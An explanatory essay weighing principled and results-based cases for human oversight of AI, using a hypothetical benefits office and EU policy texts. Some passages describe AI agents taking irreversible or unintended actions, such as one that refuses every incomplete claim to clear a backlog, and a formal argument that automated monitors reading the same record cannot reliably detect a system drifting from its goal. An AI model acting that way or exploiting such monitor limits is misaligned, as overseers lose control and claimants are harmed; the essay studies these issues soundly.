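# Must humans oversee AI systems, or can the systems check each other?

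## The question and the terms it uses

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people can understand, monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system in use. European policy has treated it as a condition of trustworthy AI since 2019, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires it for high-risk systems, the category with the Act's strictest requirements. Critics argue that people oversee machines badly, and some of them would rather have automated systems check one another.

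Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to grant or refuse 10,000 claims a month, and the system gets 5% of them, or 500, wrong. Some of those 500 claimants qualify for the money but are refused, and they may complain. The others get money they don't legally qualify for, and most of them won't complain.

One obvious remedy is for a caseworker to read the decisions and change the ones she thinks are wrong. Another is to install a second system that compares each claim with other records, such as tax returns and employers' payroll reports, and decides it again. Only two answers are possible, so when the systems disagree, one of them must be wrong, and the office knows to look at that file again. When they agree, the decision stands, even if both are wrong.

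A caseworker works about 167 hours a month, or 10,000 minutes, so one who reads all 10,000 files in a month has one minute for each. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the office needs ten caseworkers. The second system can read all the files overnight, but its usefulness depends on whether it makes mistakes on the same claims as the first.

### Principle, law and results

Whether the office must have the caseworker depends on what "must" means. An ethical principle may require her. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines base human oversight on respect for human autonomy, the principle that AI should leave people able to make their own choices. The law may also require her, since Article 14 of the AI Act obliges the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them. Or she may just catch enough of the 500 errors to justify the cost.

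The answers can differ. Suppose the caseworker clicks "confirm" 10,000 times without reading anything, an extreme case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The office can point to a person who signed every decision, but all 500 errors go through. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". Suppose instead that the second system finds all 500 errors by itself. The practical case for keeping the caseworker then mostly disappears. Someone who believes that the state owes a person a human decision before it refuses her money to live on would still want the caseworker there, and the office's lawyer would still have to check what the statute requires.

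So figures on how many errors people catch are good evidence about whether oversight works, but much weaker evidence about whether a principle demands it. They still have some bearing on the principle, because its defenders often rest it partly on a factual claim. The lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło, in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, argues that only humans can understand the broader context in which an AI system operates and identify the risks it poses. Evidence about what people can do could weaken that claim.

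### Human in the loop, on the loop, in command

The 2019 guidelines name three arrangements for oversight. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the policy paper that endorsed the guidelines, briefly defines each.

With a *human in the loop*, a person takes part in each decision before it has effect. In the benefits office, the AI system drafts a decision, and no letter goes out until the caseworker has signed or changed it. The Commission describes this as human intervention in every decision cycle and adds that in many cases it is "neither possible nor desirable". The phrase also has older meanings. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the human operator has to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person has to authorise the consequential act, and to machine learning, where people's corrections become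 material for further training. The caseworker may do all three at once, looking for wrong refusals, authorising decisions with her signature, and making changes that train the next version of the system. A signature given in two seconds is enough to authorise a refusal, but two seconds is too short to notice that the refusal is wrong.

A *human on the loop* watches the system run and can step in. The letters now go out automatically, and the caseworker follows them on a screen and opens a file when something looks odd to her. If she does nothing, the refusal goes out, whereas with a human in the loop the claim would wait for her.

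Being on the loop can mean very different amounts of supervision. Wojdyło, in In Principle, sorts the variants by timing (whether the overseer learns of a decision before, as or after it takes effect) and by coverage (whether she follows every decision or only a selection). If each refusal sits on the caseworker's screen for a day before the letter leaves, and she has time to read them all, this is close to having a human in the loop. If she instead opens 500 files at random at the end of the month, she should expect to find about 25 errors if she recognises every one, and the other 475 errors stand. From that sample she can estimate that the system's error rate is between 3% and 7%, with the usual 95% margin. That is enough to notice that the system has broken down, but it does nothing for the claimants whose files she didn't open. Waiting for complaints is another way to select files, and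 it leaves out nearly everyone whom the system wrongly paid.

A *human in command* decides whether, when and for what purpose the office uses the system, without watching each decision. In the example, this is the office's director, who may stop the system from handling disability claims or give all the work back to her staff. The Commission's definition covers the system's operation and its economic, social, legal and ethical effects. Wojdyło illustrates the role with a system that decides pay rises. Nobody examines the individual awards, and the overseers check only that the results as a whole meet a set level of parity.

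The director can see things that the caseworker can't, so command isn't necessarily the weakest of the three, even though the person looks least closely. Suppose that 300 of the 500 errors fall on the 1,000 claims from self-employed people. Their error rate is 30%, while everyone else's is 200 in 9,000, or about 2%. A caseworker who reads 100 files in order of arrival will see about ten from self-employed claimants, with three wrong decisions among them, and two more wrong decisions among the other ninety. The caseworker is unlikely to notice a pattern in so few errors. A monthly table of errors by type of employment shows it immediately, provided that someone has first established which decisions were wrong. An office might therefore well want both command and closer supervision. Wojdyło thinks that command should always be present, so the choice is how much close supervision to add.

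### Data, decisions and purposes

*Machine cross-checking* means that automated systems compare or review each other's data or decisions, with no person in the check. A casual version, in which a person passes text between the systems, is already common. The United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake* describes how people give one AI system's summary or analysis to another for a second opinion. It warns that the second model tends not to scrutinise the text, because developers build these models to assist. Such a check lacks *independence*. A checker is independent when it is no more likely to fail on the cases the first system gets wrong than on others.

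A lot also depends on what the second system checks, and here the benefits office has at least three possibilities.

One system can check the data that goes into another. For example, a benefits office might mistakenly record a claimant's monthly income of €1,400 as €2,400, causing the system to refuse the claim. Software that compares the file with the employer's payroll report would find the mismatch without having to apply benefit law.

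It can check the system's decision. Suppose every figure in the file is right, but the system has treated a letter about a permanent disability as one about a week's sick leave. Comparing records won't reveal the error, because the records agree. A person or another system has to decide the claim again from the same file and compare the answers.

Or it can check the purpose and the rules. Imagine that the law leaves a child's scholarship out of household income, but the office's rules omit the exemption. The fault is then in the *specification*, the statement of what a system should do, which people use to judge its output. Both systems count the scholarship and agree to refuse the claim. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, puts these jobs under separate headings. Specification and validation cover defining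 the system's purpose, while verification covers whether the system works as specified.

The scholarship case also makes the figure of 500 errors uncertain. If the office counts errors against its own rules, then refusing these families is correct and none of them appear in the 500. Measured against the law, the refusals are all errors and the true total is higher. A second system built on the same rules will not find them. Neither will a caseworker who faithfully follows the office manual, so a checker's being human does not help by itself. The checker needs to work from something other than the faulty rules. It could be a caseworker who knows the statute or, conceivably, a system that takes the statute as its input.

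No record exists to check the answers to some questions about purpose, such as whether a child's scholarship should count as household income or whether a machine should refuse anyone the money they live on. People answer these questions when they pass a law or decide to buy a system, and a human in command can reopen them.

### Who holds which view

The view that oversight is a matter of principle is found mainly in the 2019 guidelines and among lawyers who read the AI Act in light of them. According to Wojdyło, European lawmakers chose to give humans primacy despite many doubts, and that choice stands even though machines exceed human abilities in some areas. He would let machines help the overseer, for instance by supplying information, but not replace her.

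Others value oversight for the harm it prevents. Mitchell and colleagues defend it mainly on this ground: AI agents take wrong actions whose consequences can be hard or impossible to reverse, so somebody has to be able to catch them. They want companies to redesign the overseer's job so that she can do it properly. But the same premise can also lead someone to prefer automated checks to human ones. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that an automated check would replace the user's approval by default in the company's coding agent, and cited a test in which the check caught most dangerous commands and human reviewers caught few. Anthropic ran that test on its own product, but its reasoning is what one would expect from anyone who judges oversight by results.

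The proposal that machines should check machines comes largely from people who build, sell or write about automated systems. At a panel covered by Fortune (2026), several speakers, including Olson of the self-driving company May Mobility, recommended designing systems that can regulate each other. In *AI auditing AI*, an article for a news site on state and local government, Shark (2025) notes that nearly every AI policy tells people to provide oversight and control, even though people cannot keep up with the systems. He proposes that AI systems audit other AI systems, but wants human judgement to remain the final arbiter. An article in SiliconANGLE (2026) also calls for AI to oversee AI and denies that this removes humans from governance.

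The camps therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. These advocates of machine checking would no longer have the caseworker review most of the 10,000 files, but they would keep the director in charge. The camps disagree about whether a human in command is enough, and whether she can really command a system when everything she knows about it comes from other machines.

### AI agents in 2025 and 2026

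People have argued about supervising automatic machinery for decades. The argument has become more pressing because of AI agents, systems that use other software to carry out many steps on their own. Bengio and colleagues report that deployment of agents increased sharply during 2025, that the agents also became more autonomous, and that the momentum continued into early 2026.

The benefits office's original system produced one decision per claim, but an agent might look up the tax record, write to the employer, query the population register, draft the letter and alter the payment file. At a plausible guess of 20 actions per claim, the office has 200,000 actions a month to oversee. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 556 hours, the full working time of more than three people, and ten seconds is hardly enough to read a line and think about it. An action along the way may also cause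 harm that deciding the claim a second time would not reveal, such as telling an employer that a worker has applied for benefits.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents generate intermediate actions faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that users who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Review is even harder in workflows with tens or hundreds of steps, whose records SiliconANGLE describes as too long and dense for a person to interpret. The companies that build the most advanced models have responded by using AI to oversee AI in their own work, including safety evaluations. Bengio and colleagues warn that the companies' human operators may therefore struggle to understand and verify this oversight.

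In 2019 the European Commission said that the less oversight a human can exercise over an AI system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs. Making up for less oversight with more testing is workable for a system that only grants or refuses claims, since the office can run it on thousands of old files and count the mistakes. It is much harder for agents. Their makers design them to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take in advance. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing behaviour over many steps costs more than most organisations that use agents can afford.

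## The case that principle requires human oversight

The fullest statement of this view comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people the European Commission brought together to write ethics guidelines. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines have no legal force and are meant for everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, including government bodies such as benefits offices.

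### From autonomy to oversight

The group drew a short list of ethical principles from the fundamental rights in the EU treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, then turned the principles into requirements that people building or using AI could act on. It borrowed the principles from AI4People, a project that had compared dozens of earlier proposals and sorted them under four headings from medical ethics: doing good, doing no harm, autonomy and justice. In medicine, autonomy is mainly the patient's right to decide what happens to her.

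The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) defines autonomy as "freedom from subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems" and requires that people who interact with AI keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves". Under the guidelines, this gives consumers and users a right to decide whether to be subject to AI decisions, a right to know about them, and rights to opt out and withdraw. On this reading the claimant resembles the patient, and she could ask for a person to decide her claim. If 500 of the 10,000 claimants did so, proper review would take 5,000 minutes, half of one caseworker's month. The other 9,500 would keep the machine's decision, and the office would have respected their autonomy too, as long as it had told them about the choice.

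The group's final text kept the phrase about self-determination, but now ruled out only unjustified subordination. It went further by adding that the division of work between people and AI should leave meaningful opportunity for human choice, and that this "means securing human oversight over work processes in AI systems". Oversight is therefore part of how the office organises its work, and no longer depends on a claimant asking for it.

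The list of requirements changed in the same direction. The draft had ten, including separate entries for human oversight and respect for human autonomy. The final list, on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, has seven, and the first is "human agency and oversight". Under it, AI systems should help people make informed decisions, and people should have proper means of overseeing them.

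The argument that principle requires human oversight seems to rest on three claims. People should govern their own lives and institutions. A system that makes decisions can take choices away from them, sometimes without their noticing. They keep those choices only if they can see what the system does and step in. The group asserted the third claim more than it argued for it, and critics who regard oversight as a means to good results tend to attack it.

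The final text complicates this case by demanding, as the Commission also did, more testing and stricter governance where oversight is weaker. If testing can make up for missing oversight, then oversight starts to look like one safety measure among several. The group favored oversight both because it helps stop AI from undermining human autonomy and because it helps prevent other adverse effects.

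Someone who holds the principled view can make sense of the sentence, because governance also consists of people making decisions. Suppose the office stops reading every file and samples 500 a month. To compensate, it tests the system on more old claims and gives the director firmer rules about when to suspend it. Part of the caseworker's control has passed to the director. On this reading, the office must have someone who can switch the system off, however much testing it does.

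The principle covers the citizens in whose name the office acts, the claimant, and the caseworker who uses the system. Its defenders have a separate argument for each, and any one of these arguments could fail even if the other two are sound.

### Who decides what the machine is for

The argument from collective choice concerns citizens:

1. What a public system is for, whom it should serve and which mistakes it may risk making are questions about how people live together.
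2. The authority to settle these questions belongs to the people who live with the answers, or to institutions that answer to those people.
3. A machine has no such authority of its own. It can only apply goals that somebody with authority has set.
4. People lose this authority in practice if they cannot find out what a system does with their goals, or cannot revise the goals or stop the system.
5. So people must remain able to understand, revise and stop the system.

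The Expert Group's draft contains parts of this argument. It says that political power is "human centric and bounded", and a footnote gives workers a right to decide, individually and collectively, how AI systems operate where they work. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (2019), the law professor Simon Chesterman explains why public bodies are a special case. He separates three worries about machines that act without human input. Driverless cars raise practical problems of managing risk. Autonomous weapons raise the moral question of whether people may hand over certain decisions at all. When public authorities delegate their powers to algorithms, he sees a "legitimacy gap". A benefits office, for example, may refuse someone money because a parliament gave it that power. If an algorithm made the decision, even a very accurate one, claimants could be unable to trace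 a refusal back to anyone the parliament empowered.

A sceptic might attack the second premise by imagining a machine that predicts what voters want better than their parliament does. The natural reply is that an accurate election forecast doesn't put anyone in office. People care about having made the decision as well as about its content. This reply is strong for questions such as whether a child's scholarship should count as household income. It is much weaker for whether a particular payslip shows €1,400 or €2,400, because nobody needs a mandate to read a figure correctly.

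The conclusion requires only legislators who can change the rules and a director who can find out what the system does and stop it, an arrangement called "human in command." It doesn't require a caseworker to read any particular file, although the director may not know what the system is doing unless people read some files.

### What the office owes the claimant

The argument from dignity concerns the person who receives the decision:

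1. A public body that makes a serious decision about a person owes her treatment as an individual, with circumstances and reasons of her own.
2. To treat her that way, someone has to consider what her situation means for her, and whether the rules fit it.
3. Only someone who can understand a human situation can do this, and machines cannot.
4. So the public body owes her a human judgement.

The first premise is close to the wording of the draft, under which people should receive the respect due to them as individuals, "rather than merely as data subjects". Chesterman makes a similar point using the philosopher Immanuel Kant's idea that people are ends in themselves and never only a means to something else. He grants that an algorithm may be fair and consistent where similar facts should lead to similar treatment. But when decisions affect people's rights and obligations, he is concerned that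 an automated process risks treating them purely as means.

An American system called NarxCare illustrates the second premise. When a patient asks for opioids, it screens her whole history of medication purchases to predict whether she might be addicted. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that this history can include painkillers she bought for a pet. These purchases raise suspicion, and the system doesn't process the innocent explanation, which a doctor could learn by asking her.

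The strength of this argument depends on what "understand" means in the third premise. If the claim is only that machines miss relevant context, better machines may make it false. Buijsman and colleagues themselves suggest that a supporting system could pick out prescriptions from vets, which would solve the problem without a doctor's insight. If the claim is that only a being who could lose her own income can grasp what losing it means, evidence of accuracy cannot refute it. But a claimant may reasonably ask why she should prefer a sympathetic caseworker who makes more mistakes. The opt-out in the draft is a sensible answer, since it lets each claimant choose between caseworker and machine.

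The argument also leaves open when the human judgement should come. The Expert Group's draft refers to a right to "human-centric appeal, review and/or scrutiny" of AI decisions, so a judgement after the decision would be enough. If 3,000 of the 10,000 decisions are refusals, a proper ten-minute review of each takes three caseworkers. If 200 of those claimants appeal and the office reviews only their files, it needs a fifth of one caseworker. But reviewing only appeals leaves out people who can't manage to ask for a review, such as someone too ill to write, whose case may be exactly the kind that the argument is about.

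### What happens to the caseworker

The argument from agency concerns the people who make decisions with the system's help. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), who work on AI ethics and oversight, define human agency as the capacity to make informed decisions and hold that AI systems should actively preserve and reinforce it. The argument runs:

1. People govern their own work only if they can judge when a decision serves their aims, and only if the aims are really theirs.
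2. Someone who receives a system's outputs with no sign of when they are unreliable cannot judge this well.
3. If she goes on working this way, she loses skill and confidence, and she may take on the system's leanings without noticing.
4. So organisations should arrange work with AI in a way that keeps people exercising their own judgement.

Buijsman and colleagues make the most detailed case for it. They argue that domain-specific autonomy is at stake, meaning the capacity to govern one's own actions within an area of skill. Its two parts, competence and authenticity, match the two halves of the first premise.

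Buijsman and colleagues support the second premise by comparing AI with other tools. A radiologist who sees that a patient isn't holding her breath during a scan pauses it, because she knows the image will be poor. An AI system usually gives its user no comparable warning, and it can assign high confidence to a wildly wrong answer. The user knows that the system is right 95% of the time, say, but not whether the file in front of her is one of the other 5%. Buijsman and colleagues report that popular techniques for explaining outputs have shown little or no benefit in tests with users. They put more hope in warnings about particular cases, such as an input that looks unlike anything in the system's training data. For example, a benefits system could flag a claimant with income from three countries.

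Evidence for the third premise comes from studies of professionals and students. Financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to do the tasks unaided. Auditors who had mainly worked with support software performed audit tasks less well than colleagues with similar experience. In a study of students reviewing each other's work, an AI tool improved their comments, but the comments became shorter and more generic once the researchers took the tool away.

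Biased AI can also change people's own views, which is perhaps more disturbing. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that the researchers had biased one way or the other. Both the posts and the opinions people gave afterwards leaned the model's way. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view. Vicente and Matute found something similar when people classified medical images. Those who had worked with a biased AI kept making more errors after it was gone.

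This is reasonable evidence that the effects exist, but weaker evidence that they last. The financial professionals' accounts were self-reported, Vicente and Matute measured only one unaided task afterwards, and Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that the student study didn't follow long-term use. They also accept that some loss of skill is harmless. A programmer who writes code less well alone but better with an assistant may have lost nothing that matters. Likewise, a caseworker could forget how to calculate a housing allowance by hand without much harm. It would matter more if she could no longer recognise an unfair refusal, because then she couldn't oversee the system properly.

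This argument counts against the most familiar kind of oversight, in which the AI drafts a decision and the caseworker corrects it. Buijsman and colleagues think correcting an AI is a bad job to give people, because its failures are rare and hard to spot and the corrector gets little practice. They cite a study in which the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports.

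They recommend giving people independent work instead. In a breast-cancer screening study, one radiologist and an AI system read the scans separately, in place of the usual two radiologists, and the patient went for further tests if either flagged a problem. This saved a great deal of effort and found a larger share of cancers, while the radiologist went on reading scans as before. Similarly, a caseworker in the benefits office could decide 1,000 claims a month without seeing the system's answers. At ten minutes each, this would be a full-time job, and it would maintain her ability to judge claims.

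### Why agreement between machines isn't enough

Those who hold the principled view argue that additional AI systems, however many, cannot replace human oversight. In their view, agreement between machines may show that the machines are consistent, but it gives nobody authority over a claimant, and only people can judge whether the goal is right.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give part of this reply a formal basis. They consider a monitor that reads a system's internal record (everything the system can read, including its inputs, outputs and logs) and must determine whether the system still serves its authorised goal. Suppose that two runs could leave the same record, although the system has drifted from the goal in only one of them. The monitor gives the same verdict on both runs, so it is wrong about one of them. A second monitor that reads the same record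 has the same problem, and so does any method of combining their votes. The result rules out a guarantee of correct verdicts, but a monitor could still be right most of the time.

Their everyday example is a reference in an academic paper. An entry with an author, title, journal and year looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so nobody can tell by rereading the paper. They report that early in 2026, about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that doesn't exist.

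The office whose rules omit the exemption for scholarships is in the same position. Its files, rules and refusals would look the same if parliament had wanted scholarships counted, so a system that reads only these can't tell whether parliament intended the exemption.

A person or a machine has to bring in the statute from outside. Li and colleagues call the point where such information enters an anchor, and they don't require a person at every anchor. A machine can look up a statute or search the literature. They would automate checks that people have validated, and they think work such as proof checking or reconciling payments could need almost no outside checks during operation. Their formal result therefore supports bringing in outside information, but does little by itself to support requiring a human caseworker.

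The claim about authority is separate. Suppose the statute is clear and the question is whether to change it so that scholarships count from next year. The answer can't be looked up. Li and colleagues argue that AI can analyse the options and give advice, but that setting or revising a goal requires standing, which institutions confer under their own rules. Their mathematics assumes this, because they define the principal, the party who authorises the goal, as a person or an institution. It therefore can't be used to persuade someone who doubts the claim, and they say openly that society has to judge whether a principal's standard is legitimate. Few advocates of machine checking dispute the claim, though, since they too would keep the director in charge.

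### The answer to rubber-stamping

Defenders of human oversight argue that the caseworker who clicks "confirm" 10,000 times without reading anything doesn't undermine their principle, though the example may seem to. They say the principle requires effective oversight, so the caseworker's office has breached it, and a breach doesn't show that the duty doesn't exist, just as tax evasion doesn't show that nobody owes tax.

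The reply depends on a definition of effective oversight. The In Principle commentary describes the aim as keeping humans in "intellectual and factual control" of the process. A caseworker must understand the file to have intellectual control, and must also be able to change the outcome to have factual control. An organisation can take away factual control without changing the software. Doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises can be labelled overprescribers, and then risk losing their licence and even prosecution. A benefits office that reprimanded caseworkers for overriding the system too often would have the same effect. Li and colleagues add that whoever signs off needs evidence and time as well as the power to act.

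The overseer in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 lacked much of this. An Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. Chesterman recounts that the police concluded the safety driver, whose job was to step in, had most likely been watching a television show. The car's software determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that it needed to brake hard, but its emergency braking was disabled and it had no means of alerting the driver. A defender of the principle would say that Uber had put a person in the car without setting up oversight.

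Chesterman also draws from the case the less comfortable lesson that people who aren't actively driving are unlikely to stay attentive enough to take over in an emergency. Several carmakers have decided to skip the level of automation that relies on their doing so. If nobody can do the job, it is odd to blame an organisation for doing it badly. A defender of the principle can answer that the organisation shouldn't create such a job. For the benefits office, this means hiring the ten caseworkers, automating fewer claims or finding some other arrangement that works. This answer is consistent but expensive, and a defender who won't accept the expense is left requiring only a human signature.

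It is also hard to find out whether oversight is effective. An inspector can check documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy against fixed standards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that effective human oversight, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires, doesn't easily fit these methods. In July 2020 the Expert Group turned its guidelines into a self-assessment checklist for organisations. A checklist can establish that the caseworker has an override button, but hardly that she would use it when she should. The office could learn more by slipping 100 files with known errors into her pile. If she approves 95 of them, the office knows it has breached the principle. Without some such test, a defender of the principle could dismiss every failure as improper oversight, so no evidence would count against the view.

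### The Asilomar principle

People who want humans in charge but doubt that humans should watch every system can adopt a looser principle. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Under the "Human Control" principle, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", to accomplish objectives that people have chosen.

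The Asilomar principle differs from the European guidelines in what it requires after the choice to delegate. Suppose the director decides in January that the system will handle all claims, and nobody looks at it again until December. She chose whether and how to delegate, and she set the objective, so on a literal reading she has kept to the Asilomar principle. Under the guidelines she has failed, because nobody was able to notice a problem and step in. Both include the idea that people set the goals, but the Asilomar wording includes nothing about a claimant's right to a human judgement or a caseworker's skill.

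The principle may even be too easy to satisfy. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene said it isn't clear what would violate it, since people build AI systems and so in some sense delegate every decision to them. He took the point to be that people should delegate consciously. The operator of a walking robot, for example, doesn't choose the angle of each step but has decided to leave the steps to the robot.

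Greene worried about systems that act more flexibly, because it is hard to delegate anything to them without delegating everything. Someone who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that he mustn't break the law or spend all the company's money on it. If the director tells an AI agent to clear the backlog by Friday, and it refuses every claim with a missing document, it is hard to say whether she chose to delegate that decision. She would have to watch the agent to find out what she had delegated, and the Asilomar principle would then require something close to the oversight in the guidelines.

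The people Conn interviewed disagreed about how much control humans should keep. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought the need for meaningful human control depends on the decision, but warned that without it people may not know who is responsible. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, wanted humans in the loop until systems had shown that leaving them out is more often beneficial. He thought the most dangerous stage is when people are told to sit back because the system works 99% of the time. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thought people can accept machine decisions that match what they would decide themselves with enough intelligence, data and time, and need to intervene only when the decisions don't match.

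## The case that oversight is a means, judged by its results

Someone can accept the 2019 guidelines' emphasis on human autonomy and still doubt that it obliges anyone to supervise a machine. In the benefits office, the caseworker who reviews decisions, the claimant who receives one and the voters whose parliament made the rules all have autonomy, and a review that gives the caseworker more control can leave the claimant with less. An autonomous person may also choose not to supervise. Many critics therefore treat oversight as a means and think it is worth having only where it works.

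### Whose autonomy?

Carina Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. A person has authenticity when her beliefs, values and motives are her own and don't come from manipulation. She has agency when she can act on them, which requires real options. Prunkl points out that policy documents on AI use "autonomy" for both, although protecting people from online manipulation requires very different measures from giving a passenger authority over a driverless car. The car also affects the pedestrian in front of it, and the passenger's authority may not help him.

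For the claimant, agency matters most. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, count money and other material resources among the preconditions of autonomy. A claimant who can't pay her rent has few options left, whether a person or a machine refused her claim. Prunkl makes a similar point about loan applicants in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*. An automated refusal can damage an applicant's autonomy, but it does so because he loses options, not because the system worked unsupervised.

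Laitinen and Sahlgren propose judging machines by their effects on the people subject to them. A clock has no duty to show the time, but it ought to be readable. Likewise, an AI system has no duties, but it ought to be such that it doesn't obstruct anyone's autonomy. Engineers, sellers, users and legislators have the duty to ensure this. By this test, a caseworker's review helps a claimant's autonomy only if it changes something for the claimant.

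Human review may make the results worse. Suppose that 250 of the 500 errors are wrong refusals, and that the office hires the ten caseworkers, gives every file its ten minutes and lets the caseworkers overrule the system freely. They correct 100 of the wrong refusals, but they also distrust some honest claimants and refuse 150 people whose claims the system had rightly granted. The review is genuine, yet the office now refuses 300 people money that the law gives them, instead of 250. These numbers are invented, but something comparable happens in American courts. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reports that judges often overrule an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, and so detain more people.

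A caseworker can also wrong a claimant while attending closely to her case. Laitinen and Sahlgren list paternalism, deciding for someone according to one's own idea of what is best for her, as a form of disrespect for autonomy. A caseworker who holds back a lump sum because she thinks the claimant will waste it is using human judgement, but she is also taking a choice away from the claimant.

The public's autonomy can also count against the caseworker's discretion. If parliament exempts scholarships and a caseworker refuses the families anyway because she finds the exemption unfair, she overrides the voters' representatives. Green describes this as a standing dilemma for officials who apply policy to individuals. Discretion lets them respond to circumstances that no rule covers, but it also exposes people to the biases of unelected officials.

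Defenders of the guidelines may reply that good oversight serves the caseworker, the claimant and the public at once. Often it will, but that is a prediction about how reviews turn out, and the office can check it.

### Choosing not to supervise

Prunkl argues that people can hand a task to an AI system without giving up their autonomy, as long as they do it voluntarily and with enough information. In Prunkl's example, Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping, telling him to choose what he wants. Nobody forced her to ask him or to eat what he buys, so she has hardly given up her autonomy. Prunkl also argues that depending on the system doesn't amount to giving up autonomy, since people already depend on electricity and on each other, and that what matters is whether the dependence is legitimate.

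If that is right, respect for a person's autonomy can't require her to watch everything she delegates, because that requirement would itself take a choice from her. Some claimants might have good reasons to prefer an unsupervised decision. In a small town, for example, a claimant with a psychiatric diagnosis may not want a caseworker who is also a neighbour to read the file.

But Sarah delegates her own shopping, whereas the office delegates decisions about other people, so the director's consent isn't the claimant's. Prunkl notes this gap in the proposal that "humans" should decide what to delegate. The word could mean users, operators, citizens or everybody, and the requirements differ greatly depending on which is meant. If it means operators, the director's signature is enough. If it means the people affected, the office has to offer every claimant a choice. If it means citizens, parliament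 or some other elected body has to approve the system.

The choice also has to be real. Suppose the system decides overnight and a caseworker takes three months. A claimant whose rent is due on Friday will choose the system, but her choice is hardly free. The office could fix this by keeping the wait for a human decision short.

Laitinen and Sahlgren count "cognitive heteronomy", in which someone willingly defers to another instead of forming her own judgement, among the threats to autonomy. They follow Immanuel Kant in thinking that blind obedience to authority, even when nobody forces it, is a failure to exercise autonomy, and they want AI systems to discourage deference. So voluntary delegation can still threaten autonomy.

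The objection holds against blind deference, but a person can also defer for reasons she understands and endorses. A director who has tested the system on 5,000 old claims and found that it makes fewer mistakes than her staff has formed her own judgement about the system, though not about each claim. A caseworker who accepts a refusal because the computer is usually right is in a worse position, because the office employs her to judge that particular file.

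### Keeping the choice open

Sarah can take back the job of shopping. If John brings home nothing but crisps, she will notice at dinner and go herself next week. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, whose "decide-to-delegate" model Prunkl discusses, likewise say that people should be free to choose which decisions they hand to AI and able to reverse the choice. Laitinen and Sahlgren also hold that a person's judgements stay in place until she revises them, which she can always do.

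People can autonomously make choices that are hard to undo, such as selling a house or agreeing to surgery. The case for requiring that a choice be revocable is much stronger when a public body hands over a continuing power. The people who vote next year never agreed to this year's delegation, and they lose part of their say if nobody can reverse it.

To take the work back at the right time, the director needs to know how well the system is doing. Suppose its error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. A random sample of 500 files should then contain about 50 errors instead of 25, far more than chance would explain, and checking it takes a caseworker only half a month. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who supervise a system by its aggregate performance see harm to individuals late, and in this example the office has sent out 1,000 wrong decisions by the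 time the director reads the figure.

The director also needs a way to stop the system that she would be willing to use. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that when AI does the work, its overseers lose the practice that keeps them competent. If the office has kept only one caseworker, who can decide 1,000 claims in the month after the shutdown, 9,000 people will wait for their money, so the director probably wouldn't stop the system even though she could.

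Even if an AI agent is easy to stop, people may stop it too late. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report on agents for the research institute Data & Society, discusses auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it live and steering it. Auditing and monitoring supply information, and steering lets people change the agent's course. None of them can undo something the agent has already done, such as sending a letter that tells an employer about a worker's claim.

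Respect for autonomy therefore supports authority over the system, as the argument from collective choice did. The office must also be able to carry on without the system. Claimants should know that a machine decided, and be able to correct their files and contest the result. None of this requires a person to read each claim before the decision goes out. Anyone who wants that must rely on the argument from dignity or show that reading each claim does some good.

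### What oversight achieves

On the results view, people should supervise a system when their supervision leaves those affected better off than the alternatives would. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a precedent in aviation, where aircraft makers have limited manual flying for safety. Airbus builds systems that can override the pilot to prevent an error, while Boeing lets the pilot overrule the automation. Someone who judges by results would pick whichever approach leads to fewer accidents, regardless of which leaves the human in charge.

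A director who cares about results would also ask whether the ten caseworkers might do more for claimants by answering the phone and helping people who can't fill in the form than by overseeing the system.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They hold that an overseer needs self-control and intentions that fit the role, as well as the power and information that defenders of the principle also demand.

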